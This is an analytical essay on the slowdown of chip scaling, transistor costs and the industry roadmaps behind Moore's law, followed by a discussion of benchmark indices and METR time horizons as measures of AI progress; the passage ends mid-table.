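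Clock speeds stalled, contrary to the industry's published forecasts. Processors had reached about 3 gigahertz, or three billion steps a second, by around 2005, according to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, and *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the end of the rise in 2007. The latter argues that transistor counts could not have grown for decades without Dennard scaling, because the chips would have melted. This is persuasive for the years before 2005, but transistor counts kept doubling about every two years long afterwards. Designers kept chips from overheating by holding clock speeds down and leaving much of each chip idle at any moment. Manufacturers also introduced new materials and transistor shapes, and Intel's Mark Bohr, quoted by the chip company Rambus, was confident that more such inventions would follow.

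Designers also began using the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip. Two processors running at half speed do as much work as one at full speed and use less power, because a slower circuit can run at a lower voltage. The 2006 IBM analysis projected that two generations of shrinking would allow four times as many processors on a chip at the same total power, each about 32 percent faster. That is 5.3 times the total throughput, compared with eight times under ideal Dennard scaling.

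Software gains only if it can divide its work among the processors, or cores. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, four cores make it 3.1 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it ten times as fast. Before 2005, the same program would have run faster on the next chip without dividing its work.

Designers also turned to specialised hardware, which performs one kind of task with less overhead than a general processor. Horowitz and colleagues judged that specialised hardware could improve both speed and energy use. They also judged that reformulating a problem to need less computation could cut power by orders of magnitude, more than any other method. Because these savings depend on knowledge of the task, nobody could predict them from a transistor count.

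### Are transistors still getting cheaper?

The cost of a transistor kept falling after clock speeds stalled, but analysts disagree about when, or whether, it stopped falling. One common answer is that it stopped at the 28-nanometre node, which reached production in 2011. At a 2023 conference, Milind Shah of Google said that the usual reduction, to 0.7 of the previous generation's cost, "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Or-Bach, who reports the remark, had made the same claim in 2014. He has a commercial interest in it, because he runs a company that develops chips with stacked layers, an alternative to further shrinking.

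Early evidence for the stall was weak. In a talk described by the chip-design software company Cadence, Greg Yeric of ARM pointed out that all the graphs of rising costs after 28 nanometres came from a single model-based report by the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). Chip manufacturers publish little about their costs, and Intel said at the time that its own were still falling.

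*TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each* (Live in the Future, 2026) estimates the cost per transistor at each node of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. It divides the rumoured price of a wafer by the number of transistors that would fit on it at the process's maximum density. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres.

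| Node | Year | Estimated wafer price | Millions of transistors per mm² | Dollars per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $2,000 | 2.5 | 11.30 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | $3,000 | 15.3 | 2.77 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $10,000 | 91.2 | 1.55 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,000 | 171.3 | 1.32 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | $20,000 | 291.8 | 0.97 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | $30,000 | 358.5 | 1.18 |

On these estimates, the cost fell by about 18 percent a year from 2004 to 2011 and by about 9 percent a year from 2011 to 2022, so the decline slowed at 28 nanometres. The estimates probably understate the cost at newer nodes, because real chips don't reach the peak density. Or-Bach notes, for example, that the cells of on-chip memory had stopped shrinking at the 5-nanometre node.

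TSMC's average price per wafer is also evidence against an early stall. According to *TSMC's average wafer prices increased by over 15% each year since 2019*, which uses figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the average rose by only $32 between 2005 and 2019. Wafers held many more transistors by 2019, so the average transistor must have become much cheaper.

At 2 nanometres the answer depends on the price one believes. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, disputed the widely reported figure of $30,000 per wafer. His firm, TechInsights, analyses chips and models their costs, and it had concluded from TSMC's accounts that even the volume price at 3 nanometres was thousands of dollars below the $20,000 that others quoted. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) passed on a report that 2-nanometre wafers cost only 10 to 20 percent more than 3-nanometre ones.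 TSMC says that density improved by more than 1.15 times, and the densities in the table imply 1.23. Combining these gives the change in cost per transistor from 3 to 2 nanometres:

| Rise in wafer price | Density up 1.15 times | Density up 1.23 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | −4 percent | −10 percent |
| 20 percent | +4 percent | −2 percent |
| 50 percent | +30 percent | +22 percent |

Transistor costs may be worse for large AI chips than for the average chip. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at 5 nanometres and will cost about $11 at A16, the node after 2 nanometres. Bajarin is more confident of the direction than of the amounts, and his model is private. His figure for 5 nanometres is four times the one in the table, and yield could explain part of the gap. If a process leaves one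 defect per ten square centimetres, 90 percent of one-square-centimetre chips have no defects, compared with 45 percent of eight-square-centimetre chips. Silicon for the larger chip then costs twice as much per working transistor.

Bajarin attributes the rise partly to the cost of factories. Capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nanometres and costs $28 to $30 billion at 2 nanometres and A16, an increase of 75 to 88 percent. But peak density more than doubled between 5 and 2 nanometres, so factory costs alone would have made each transistor slightly cheaper. His conclusion must therefore depend on yields, the densities that real chips achieve, or the price of wafers.

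The SemiAnalysis figures also show TSMC's wafer prices rising much faster than its production costs. The average price rose 15.9 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, reaching 2.4 times its 2019 level. Part of any recent rise in what buyers pay per transistor is therefore profit for a company with few competitors, and competition could reverse it. But costs are rising too. New lithography machines, which print the patterns on wafers, cost about $380 million each, up from $235 million. Notebookcheck reports that Intel's finance chief expects the company's next process, 14A, to cost more than the current one because of these machines. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* puts the rumoured price of an A16 wafer 50 percent above the rumoured price at 2 nanometres.

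None of these figures includes the cost of designing the chip, which IBS puts at about $51 million at 28 nanometres and $542 million at 5 nanometres. Spread over a hundred million phones, $542 million is about $5 a chip, but for a product that sells a million units it is $542 a chip. So a new node can lower the cost of a transistor for Apple and raise it for a smaller company.

The evidence suggests that cost per transistor fell much more slowly after 28 nanometres and is now roughly flat, and probably rising for the largest chips. Customers are still buying, and TSMC has received four times as many finished designs for its 2-nanometre process as it had for 3 nanometres at the same stage, according to Wang (2026), *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*.

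### What the count told people before and after

Before 2005, you could make good guesses about the next generation of chips knowing only that it would double the number of transistors in a given area. The table compares an ideal generation of that kind, assuming a constant cost per unit of wafer area, with TSMC's description of its move from 3 to 2 nanometres.

| Change from one generation to the next | Dennard scaling, k = 1.4 | TSMC, 3 nm to 2 nm |
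|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2.0 times | More than 1.15 times |
| Speed | 1.4 times | 1.15 times |
| Energy per operation | 0.36 times | 0.70 times |
| Cost per transistor | 0.5 times | 0.9 to 1.3 times |

A chip made under Dennard's rules got all four improvements at once, but TSMC's customers must choose between the 15 percent speed gain and the 30 percent power saving, or take some of each.

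A chip with more transistors can still hold more memory and more processing units. But transistor count no longer predicts how fast a given program will run or what the chip will cost, because those links depended on trends in voltage and silicon cost that have ended. Bajarin reports that the largest buyers of AI chips have stopped comparing them by cost per transistor and now compare them by work done per watt and by tokens (the short pieces of text a language model processes) per dollar of equipment.

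## Did Moore's law come true because the industry planned for it?

Planning probably helped Moore's law come true, but it can't be the whole explanation. Engineers knew how to raise the number of transistors on a chip, and from 1992 the chip industry published schedules for doing so. But by then the count had been growing steadily for three decades. The schedules also set targets for clock speed, which chipmakers missed by a wide margin. Many industries without such schedules have improved just as steadily, though usually more slowly.

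### Three ways to raise the count

In 1975 Moore divided the growth in components per chip among larger chips, finer lines and cleverness, and asked how much further each could go. The three factors multiply, so their doublings sum to the total of sixteen doublings.

| Source of growth | Factor, 1959 to 1975 | Doublings | What Moore expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | The same trend |
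| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | The same trend |
| Cleverness | About 100 | 6.7 | At most another factor of four |

Defects limited the size of a chip, but Moore saw no fundamental barrier to reducing them, and manufacturers could keep doing so as long as it was profitable. Lines had narrowed from about 25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in 1961 to 5 in 1975, and experimental transistors showed no basic problem down to about 1 micrometre. Going from 5 micrometres to 1 would shrink the area of a component 25-fold. Clever design had little room left to increase density because the newest CCD memories already packed their parts almost as tightly as possible.

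Larger chips and finer lines had together produced 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 21 months. Moore's new forecast of a doubling about every two years was therefore close to the old trend without the gains from cleverer circuit and device design.

Engineers were worse at predicting which tools they would use. Moore thought that electron beams or X-rays would print the finer lines. Many in the industry expected photolithography, which prints patterns with light, to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and Mollick notes that some companies developed expensive alternatives. But chipmakers were still using ultraviolet light in 2015, when Mack described in IEEE Spectrum the delays to its planned successor, extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength. Machines using it were supposed to arrive as early as 2004. While they waited, manufacturers printed their finest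 patterns in two passes, which took twice as long. The transistor count doesn't depend on how the transistors are printed, so the industry could miss a deadline for one tool and still reach the target count with another.

### Why chipmakers wanted a common date

A new generation of chips needs many things at once, including printing machines, materials, measuring instruments, design software and a factory that can use them all. If eight technologies must be ready, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all eight are is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43 percent. A supplier that finishes early also loses money, because nobody can use its machine yet. If everyone works to the same date, each supplier takes less risk in starting.

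Mollick's account of the 64-kilobit DRAM shows how much timing mattered. American manufacturers tried to get a head start by using techniques meant for the next generation of chips, and ran into delays. Japanese manufacturers improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market for DRAM. Five of them had prepared together between 1976 and 1979 in a research programme, and the Japanese government paid 40 percent of its cost.

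The American industry responded with joint research of its own, which Kyu traces in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*. In 1982 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, set up a corporation to fund university research. Sematech, a consortium formed in 1987, paid equipment suppliers to improve their machines. In 1992 the association sponsored the first roadmap, a published schedule of technical targets for chipmakers and their suppliers to reach by given years.

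The working groups for the first roadmap also noticed that several of them depended on contamination control, measurement and software. Companies had no department in charge of these subjects, so the work lacked either a budget or a coordinator. The 1994 edition required the groups to cover these subjects, and later editions gave some of the subjects their own groups.

### How the roadmaps worked

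The American roadmap appeared in 1992, 1994 and 1997. In 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, which led to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002) reports that 839 experts volunteered for the 2001 edition. They assumed that the cost of each function on a chip would keep falling by 25 percent a year, then worked out what every part of the industry would have to achieve.

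The DRAM figures in that edition show how a target for the whole chip becomes targets for separate groups. Memory makers wanted 59 percent more bits per chip each year, which is a fourfold increase in three years. Over those three years, lines would narrow by about 30 percent, which doubles the number of bits in a given area. Chip area would grow by 12 percent a year, adding a factor of 1.4. Designers would have to gain the remaining factor of 1.4 by improving the memory cell, the small circuit that stores one bit.

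Each edition of the roadmap looked fifteen years ahead, or about five generations. Kyu explains that companies were expected to pay for developing the first two. The whole research community would share work on the third and fourth, for which engineers had candidate methods but no proof that they would work in a factory. Universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead on the fifth. The tables coloured each target white if manufacturers had a solution, yellow if they knew of one, and red if they knew of none. People in the industry called the red area the "redbrick wall".

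In the 2001 roadmap, the wall for DRAM cell area was twelve years away. By 2007 researchers had found a solution, a radically different transistor structure, and by 2013 manufacturers were past the wall. The search started early because everyone knew in 2001 that shrinking the existing design would not be enough, and Kyu thinks it succeeded barely in time. In the 2017 roadmap, the wall was only four years away.

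The roadmaps had no budgets and did not tell companies which solution to choose. Kyu compares them to advice from expert consultants and credits them with keeping the industry on the trend for almost 25 years. The evidence for this is weak because it comes partly from the introduction to the 2005 edition, where the roadmap's own organisers praised its influence on research decisions.

The last ITRS edition, dated 2015 and published in 2016, predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because making them smaller would no longer be economical, according to MIT Technology Review. This was too pessimistic about density, which roughly doubled between TSMC's 5-nanometre process of 2020 and its 2-nanometre process of 2025, by the estimates given earlier.

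A successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, began in May 2016 under the engineering society IEEE. It covers much more than chipmaking, including autonomous machines and communications, and IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* lists a 2025 update. The IEEE Computer Society (2023) says government chip programmes in Europe, Japan and the United States use the roadmap for guidance, though that is the publisher's own claim.

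Fewer companies now need a schedule for the most advanced chips. According to Kyu, the cost of a new factory doubled about every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015, so only the largest companies could keep up. Much of the planning has moved to a few organisations that work closely together. The Belgian research centre imec publishes its own roadmap, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, develops equipment to match. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, from Always Be Curious, reports that ASML shipped the first machine of its newest type to Intel for research in December 2023, and that a second-generation version passed its acceptance tests there two years later.

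### Was it a self-fulfilling prophecy?

Moore himself thought the law was partly self-fulfilling. He told Gibbs in 1997 that companies worked hard to keep up with the curve because they knew they would lose out to rivals if they fell behind it. He also called the curve the best thing he ever did for the Japanese chip industry. Before it, the business seemed to move in random directions, which did not suit Japanese companies. Once they saw DRAM capacity go from 1 to 4 to 16 megabits, they could predict the next step as well as anyone.

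Carver Mead helped spread the idea by taking Moore's latest graphs to universities, electronics companies and the military. *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* (van Gerven, 2023) quotes Mead's view that the law is about people's belief in the future and their willingness to work for it. Mack makes a similar argument and concludes that nothing about the law was inevitable.

Mollick adds a more specific cause to this reading, international competition. Before the late 1970s, few companies made comparable chips, so when several ran late, the whole generation came late. Once Japanese companies were making the same standard memory chips, any delay by one country's manufacturers gave the others a chance to take their customers. The industry therefore had to keep to the pace whether or not anyone believed in Moore's law.

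Industry planning is a poor explanation for the early years of Moore's law. Moore told Mollick that after the 1975 forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". By Moore's reckoning, the transistor count had already grown about 65,000-fold by 1975. By Mollick's account, people in the industry did not closely identify their pace with Moore's law until the mid-1980s, and the first roadmap came several years later.

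Companies also ran well ahead of the schedule once they had one. The table compares the line widths in the 1994 roadmap with the dates Kyu gives for leading microprocessors.

| Line width in the 1994 roadmap | Planned year | Microprocessor at that width or the nearest one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 micrometres | 1995 | March 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1998 | January 1998 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | October 1999 |
| 0.13 | 2004 | July 2001 |
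| 0.10 | 2007 | May 2004 (0.09) |
| 0.07 | 2010 | January 2006 (0.065) |

The comparison is rough, because the planned years are for the first shipments of memory chips and the names of processor generations matched real dimensions less and less. Still, a gap of four years by 2006 is large. If companies had only been carrying out the plan, they would have been on time. Their early arrival fits better with Moore's remark to Gibbs that each company looks at the roadmap and tries to get ahead of it. The schedule may have sped up progress by showing everyone the minimum pace, but rivalry would then be the main cause.

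The forecasters were also too cautious about the transistor count. Allan and colleagues reported that logic transistors were shrinking only as fast as lithography improved, and that new generations would return to a three-year cycle. If chips stayed the same size, the number of transistors on a processor could then double only every three years after 2001, but chipmakers kept doubling it about every two years.

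### The clock-speed targets

The roadmap's experts also set targets for clock speed, which offer a test of how much a shared plan can do. They published them in the same table, for the same companies, and customers wanted faster processors as much as bigger memories. If publishing a target were enough to make it come true, clock speeds should have followed the plan too.

| Year | Clock-speed target in the 2001 edition |
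|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 gigahertz |
| 2004 | 4.0 |
| 2007 | 6.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 |
| 2013 | 19.3 |
| 2016 | 28.8 |

These numbers looked plausible when the committees were drafting them. Design & Reuse (2001) reported that processor makers were reaching 2.1 gigahertz that year, as the 1999 edition had planned. But around 2005 clock speeds stalled at about 3 gigahertz, less than a ninth of the 2016 target, because the chips were getting too hot. They have risen little since.

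Allan and colleagues had warned that if designers kept using existing techniques, processors would exceed the power limits of their packages more than 25-fold by the end of the period. The clock-speed targets therefore depended on inventions nobody had made yet. The 2007 edition cut the expected growth in clock speed to about 8 percent a year, starting from 4.7 gigahertz, and was the first to include allowable power as a limit on clock speed.

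The roadmap did much better on the area of a DRAM cell. The table uses the figures Kyu collected from successive editions and treats each edition's figure for its own year as the outcome, since the experts were then describing the present or near present.

| Year | Cell area planned in 2001 (square micrometres) | Area in that year's edition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.060 | 0.082 | 37 percent larger |
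| 2005 | 0.038 | 0.0514 | 35 percent larger |
| 2007 | 0.025 | 0.0277 | 11 percent larger |
| 2013 | 0.0041 | 0.0047 | 15 percent larger |

The experts revised these targets in nearly every edition, sometimes speeding them up and sometimes slowing them down. Kyu takes the revisions as a sign that prediction was hard, but the twelve-year forecast was good. The experts forecast that cells would shrink 33-fold between 2001 and 2013, and they shrank 29-fold.

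Someone who thinks Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy could reply that companies never committed themselves to the clock-speed targets, which were extrapolated from the speed of individual transistors. The roadmap's organisers did call their numbers targets, and they marked many of them as having no known solution. The reply is fair, but anyone who makes it accepts that publishing a number and badly wanting to reach it are not enough. Companies gave up on raising clock speed when it produced too much heat, and they could use their transistors for extra processor cores instead.

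### Steady progress without a roadmap

Industries that had no such plan offer another test of whether planning made Moore's law come true. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) collected data on 62 technologies in chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a mixed group that included beer, with 10 to 39 years of production figures and inflation-adjusted costs for each. Kyu thinks the chip roadmaps probably have no parallel in scale, so brewers and sugar refiners are unlikely to have had anything similar.

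The researchers tested six formulas for how cost falls, including the generalised Moore's law, based on time, and Wright's law, based on cumulative production. They fitted each formula to the data up to a given year, forecast the later years and measured the errors, then repeated this for other starting years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. They dropped one of the six, a formula that combined both laws, because it fitted past data well but forecast badly.

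Computer hardware improved faster than most of the other technologies, but its curve was also exponential. Some of the most predictable technologies were beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium. So an industry can improve at a steady exponential rate without a roadmap, and the steadiness of Moore's law is weak evidence that planning caused it.

Forecasts for a predictable technology can still have a wide range of error. Nagy and colleagues used solar-power costs up to 2009 to forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

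There are three reasons to be careful with this result. The researchers included only technologies with at least ten years of continuous data in a consistent unit, which leaves out any that failed early or changed too much to compare. They also measured the cost of a unit, not its performance, and they note that a modern transistor performs very differently from an early one. Finally, the data can't show whether chips would have improved more slowly without a roadmap, because a plan could raise the rate of improvement without changing the shape of the curve.

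Wally Rhines, the former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, goes further, arguing that the improvement would have happened anyway. His evidence, as van Gerven describes it, is a graph of the cost of an electronic switch against the total number ever made. On logarithmic scales, the graph is a straight line from vacuum tubes through single transistors to integrated circuits. Rhines considers this learning curve close to a law of nature and expects the cost of computing to keep falling after transistors stop shrinking.

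His explanation is possible, but the data on other technologies don't establish it. Production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 cases, and when that happens, nobody can tell Moore's law and Wright's law apart. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws' forecast errors. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Wright's law was only slightly better overall.

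Even if Rhines is right about the learning curve, the roadmap could still have affected the pace of progress. Under Wright's law, an industry learns faster when it produces more, and a company that trusts the forecast will build its next factory sooner. Unit costs might then have been bound to fall as production grew, but not necessarily by the dates in Moore's law.

### What a number needs before an industry can plan around it

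Kyu argues that a fifteen-year roadmap was possible only because the experts could project fairly accurately what each generation would require and predict where existing methods would fail. Dennard's rules let them do both for as long as the rules held. Once the committees had chosen a line width for a given year, simple arithmetic gave the voltage and the thickness of the insulator, and each group had a target it could check in its own laboratory.

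Engineers also had unusually many ways to raise the transistor count. The 2001 edition set a target of gates 18 nanometres long in 2010, yet the gates on Intel's 22-nanometre transistors of 2011 were 26 nanometres long. Chipmakers missed that target and the dates for extreme ultraviolet light, but the count still rose. Engineers had fewer ways to raise clock speed, because higher speeds produced more heat, a package could remove only a limited amount, and nobody found enough ways to save heat elsewhere.

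Customers also had to want each increase. The roadmap assumed that the cost of a function would fall by 25 percent a year while the market for chips grew by 15 percent a year. If prices followed costs, customers would have to buy about 53 percent more functions every year (1.15 / 0.75 = 1.53). They did so for decades, which paid for the next generation of factories. A plan to increase a number that buyers don't care about would run out of money, however well engineers understood how to increase it.

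Planning is harder without such a number, as the industry's attempt to plan beyond shrinking transistors shows. From 2005 the ITRS had a second direction, called "More than Moore", for adding abilities such as radio communication, sensing and biological functions to a chip or its package. These can be valuable, but no common unit measures progress in both radios and chemical sensors, and a supplier can't use success with one to decide what to build for the other. Mack expected this kind of progress to lack a "regular, predictable road map", because a company that makes money by adding one ability has no guarantee of making more by adding the next.

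## Do benchmark scores and time horizons work as units of AI progress?

Benchmark scores show fairly reliably which of two AI models is better, but the size of the gap between their scores has no fixed meaning. Researchers have tried to improve on raw scores with an index that combines many benchmarks and with a measure of the length of tasks a model can complete. The index has risen linearly and task length exponentially, but this difference comes mostly from the choice of axis. The price of reaching a fixed score is more like the chip industry's cost per component, though it covers only what models can already do.

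### Floors and ceilings

A raw benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks a model completes, so it can't go below 0 or above 100. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0, and a good model and an extremely good one both score 100. A benchmark can distinguish only the models in between, and models now improve so fast that they don't stay in that range long.

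Scores published by the research group Epoch AI for three mathematics benchmarks show both limits. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 92 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 1 percent on the OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates an American competition for strong students. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 scored 0 percent, to the nearest whole number, on FrontierMath, the hardest of the three, whose problems mathematicians wrote to challenge experts. Yet the same models' scores on the OTIS problems ranged from 4 to 32 percent, so they were far from equal.

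Epoch AI estimates that the best models typically approach the top score on a benchmark within one to three years. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI reports that Claude 2 scored 35 percent in July 2023 and Grok 4 scored 87 percent in July 2025. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would earn 25 percent, and two years of progress covered most of the range between that and a perfect score.

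Developers can always write a harder benchmark, but each one costs more. GPQA cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Harder questions take experts longer to write, and it costs more to pay people to attempt them to provide a human baseline. Nobody had to replace transistor count as it grew.

### Joining many benchmarks into one index

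Epoch AI's solution is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number that it infers from a model's results on many benchmarks. The method is item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch fits this formula to all the scores at once:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, or ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50 percent. An early version of the index used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. Epoch can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they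 were tested on.

Rearranging the formula turns a score into a capability:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 87 percent on the OTIS Mock AIME, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, scored 16 percent. The published scores on that benchmark imply a slope of about 0.2. For GPT-5, ln(0.87 / 0.13) is 1.90, and dividing by 0.2 puts it 9.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty. For DeepSeek-V3, ln(0.16 / 0.84) is −1.66, which puts it 8.3 points below, for a gap of 17.8 points. The index, which uses every benchmark the two models took, rates them 150.0 and 132.4, a gap of 17.6 points.

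Epoch sets the ECI's zero and the size of a point by convention, placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The ECI is therefore at best an interval scale, like Celsius, so a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80.

Epoch suggests interpreting an index value by the scores it predicts on particular benchmarks. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a gain of 14 points multiplies the odds of success by e^2.8, or about 16, which is enough to raise a score from 20 to 80 percent. According to Epoch, the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in text before answering. Going from 5 to 95 percent on the same benchmark takes 29 points, or about two years at that rate, which agrees with Epoch's estimate of how fast benchmarks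 saturate.

The record rose from 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch's trend line, fitted to data through June 2026, reaches 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90 percent prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174.

The scores of old models on the index also change, because Epoch estimates the capabilities of all models and the difficulties of all benchmarks together. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, scored 134.9 in an early version of the index and 140.6 in the September 2026 data. The difference equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. The 8086's transistor count stays the same once the counting rule is known, but Epoch will probably revise Kimi K2's score again when it adds more results.

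### Measuring tasks by the time people need

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, ties its measure to human working time, a unit from outside the benchmarks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. METR assembled 228 software tasks, each scored by a program, and paid engineers to make timed attempts at them, typically about four per task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For the 29 percent of tasks without usable times, METR relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempted each task several times.

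A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes, which means that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an engineer 4 minutes. The time that the model itself spends doesn't enter the calculation. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a logistic curve for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and a and b are fitted constants. At the 50 percent horizon the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). If a model has a 50 percent horizon of one hour and b is 0.7, each doubling of task length lowers the left side by 0.7. The model then succeeds on 67 percent of half-hour tasks, 33 percent of two-hour tasks and 11 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is about 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50 percent horizon.

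Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a record of about 24 hours for the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. *METR time horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months).

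The growth rate of time horizons has held up better than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and an error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Similarly, a constant error in transistor counts did not change their doubling time. An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time for AI, and such an error could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

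Doubling the time horizon may still not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line in log₂(t) with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

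### Why measuring is getting harder

METR's time horizon estimates for the best models are now very uncertain because those models fail few of its tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a 12-fold range. That is more than a year of progress even if horizons double every four months. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Cotra adds that there are few long tasks, and that their completion times are guessed more often than those of shorter tasks. Understanding AI reports that David Rein of METR insisted people should take the words "extremely noisy" literally.

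METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

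Unlike the earlier tasks, these need human judges. A program can check whether code works, and developers can use the same kind of check in reinforcement learning, so models improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to score. Judging whether a research idea is good takes an expert's time, and the answer may not be clear for months. Timing people on month-long tasks is also slow and expensive. METR can keep extending its suite, but each extension will cost more and depend more on opinion than the last.

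### A straight line and an exponential

The ECI graph is a straight line, which suggests steady improvement, while the graph of time horizons curves upwards ever more steeply. Critics argue that the two are the same picture with different axes, and the mathematics supports them. METR's formula can be rewritten as

p = σ(b × (log₂(horizon) − log₂(t)))

This is Epoch's formula, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. If capability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, the horizon grows exponentially when capability grows linearly. The published figures for three models fit this relationship well.

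| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon | Doublings above one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | About 5 hours | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | About 12 hours | 9.5 |

Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about four points of ECI, both from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 and from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. At ECI's growth rate of 14 points a year, horizons would double three and a half times a year, which is close to their tenfold annual growth.

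How large a step in AI progress looks depends on the measure. The move from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added seven hours to the time horizon, more than all earlier AI progress combined. On the ECI it added 5 points, about a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Few people would accept that ten weeks of work on one model achieved more than all the work before it, back to the first computers, so it is hard to treat hours as an amount of capability. Hours are a ratio scale for task length, but how task length relates to ability is unknown.

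One could relabel the ECI in the same way, with a new index equal to 2^((ECI − 130) / 10). On this index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 1, GPT-5 gets 4 and Claude Fable 5 gets 9.5, and progress has been exponential, doubling about every nine months. The new index ranks every model in the same order and, if one changes the S-shaped curve to match, predicts every benchmark score equally well. The only reason to prefer the original index is the assumption that scores follow the logistic curve.

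Epoch chose the logistic curve for convenience. Statisticians also use a curve based on the normal distribution, which usually fits exam results about as well. The table shows the capability gain that corresponds to a ten-point rise in score under each curve, with a slope of 0.2 for the logistic curve and the normal curve scaled to match it in the first row.

| Rise in score | Points gained, logistic curve | Points gained, normal curve |
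|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 percent | 2.0 | 2.0 |
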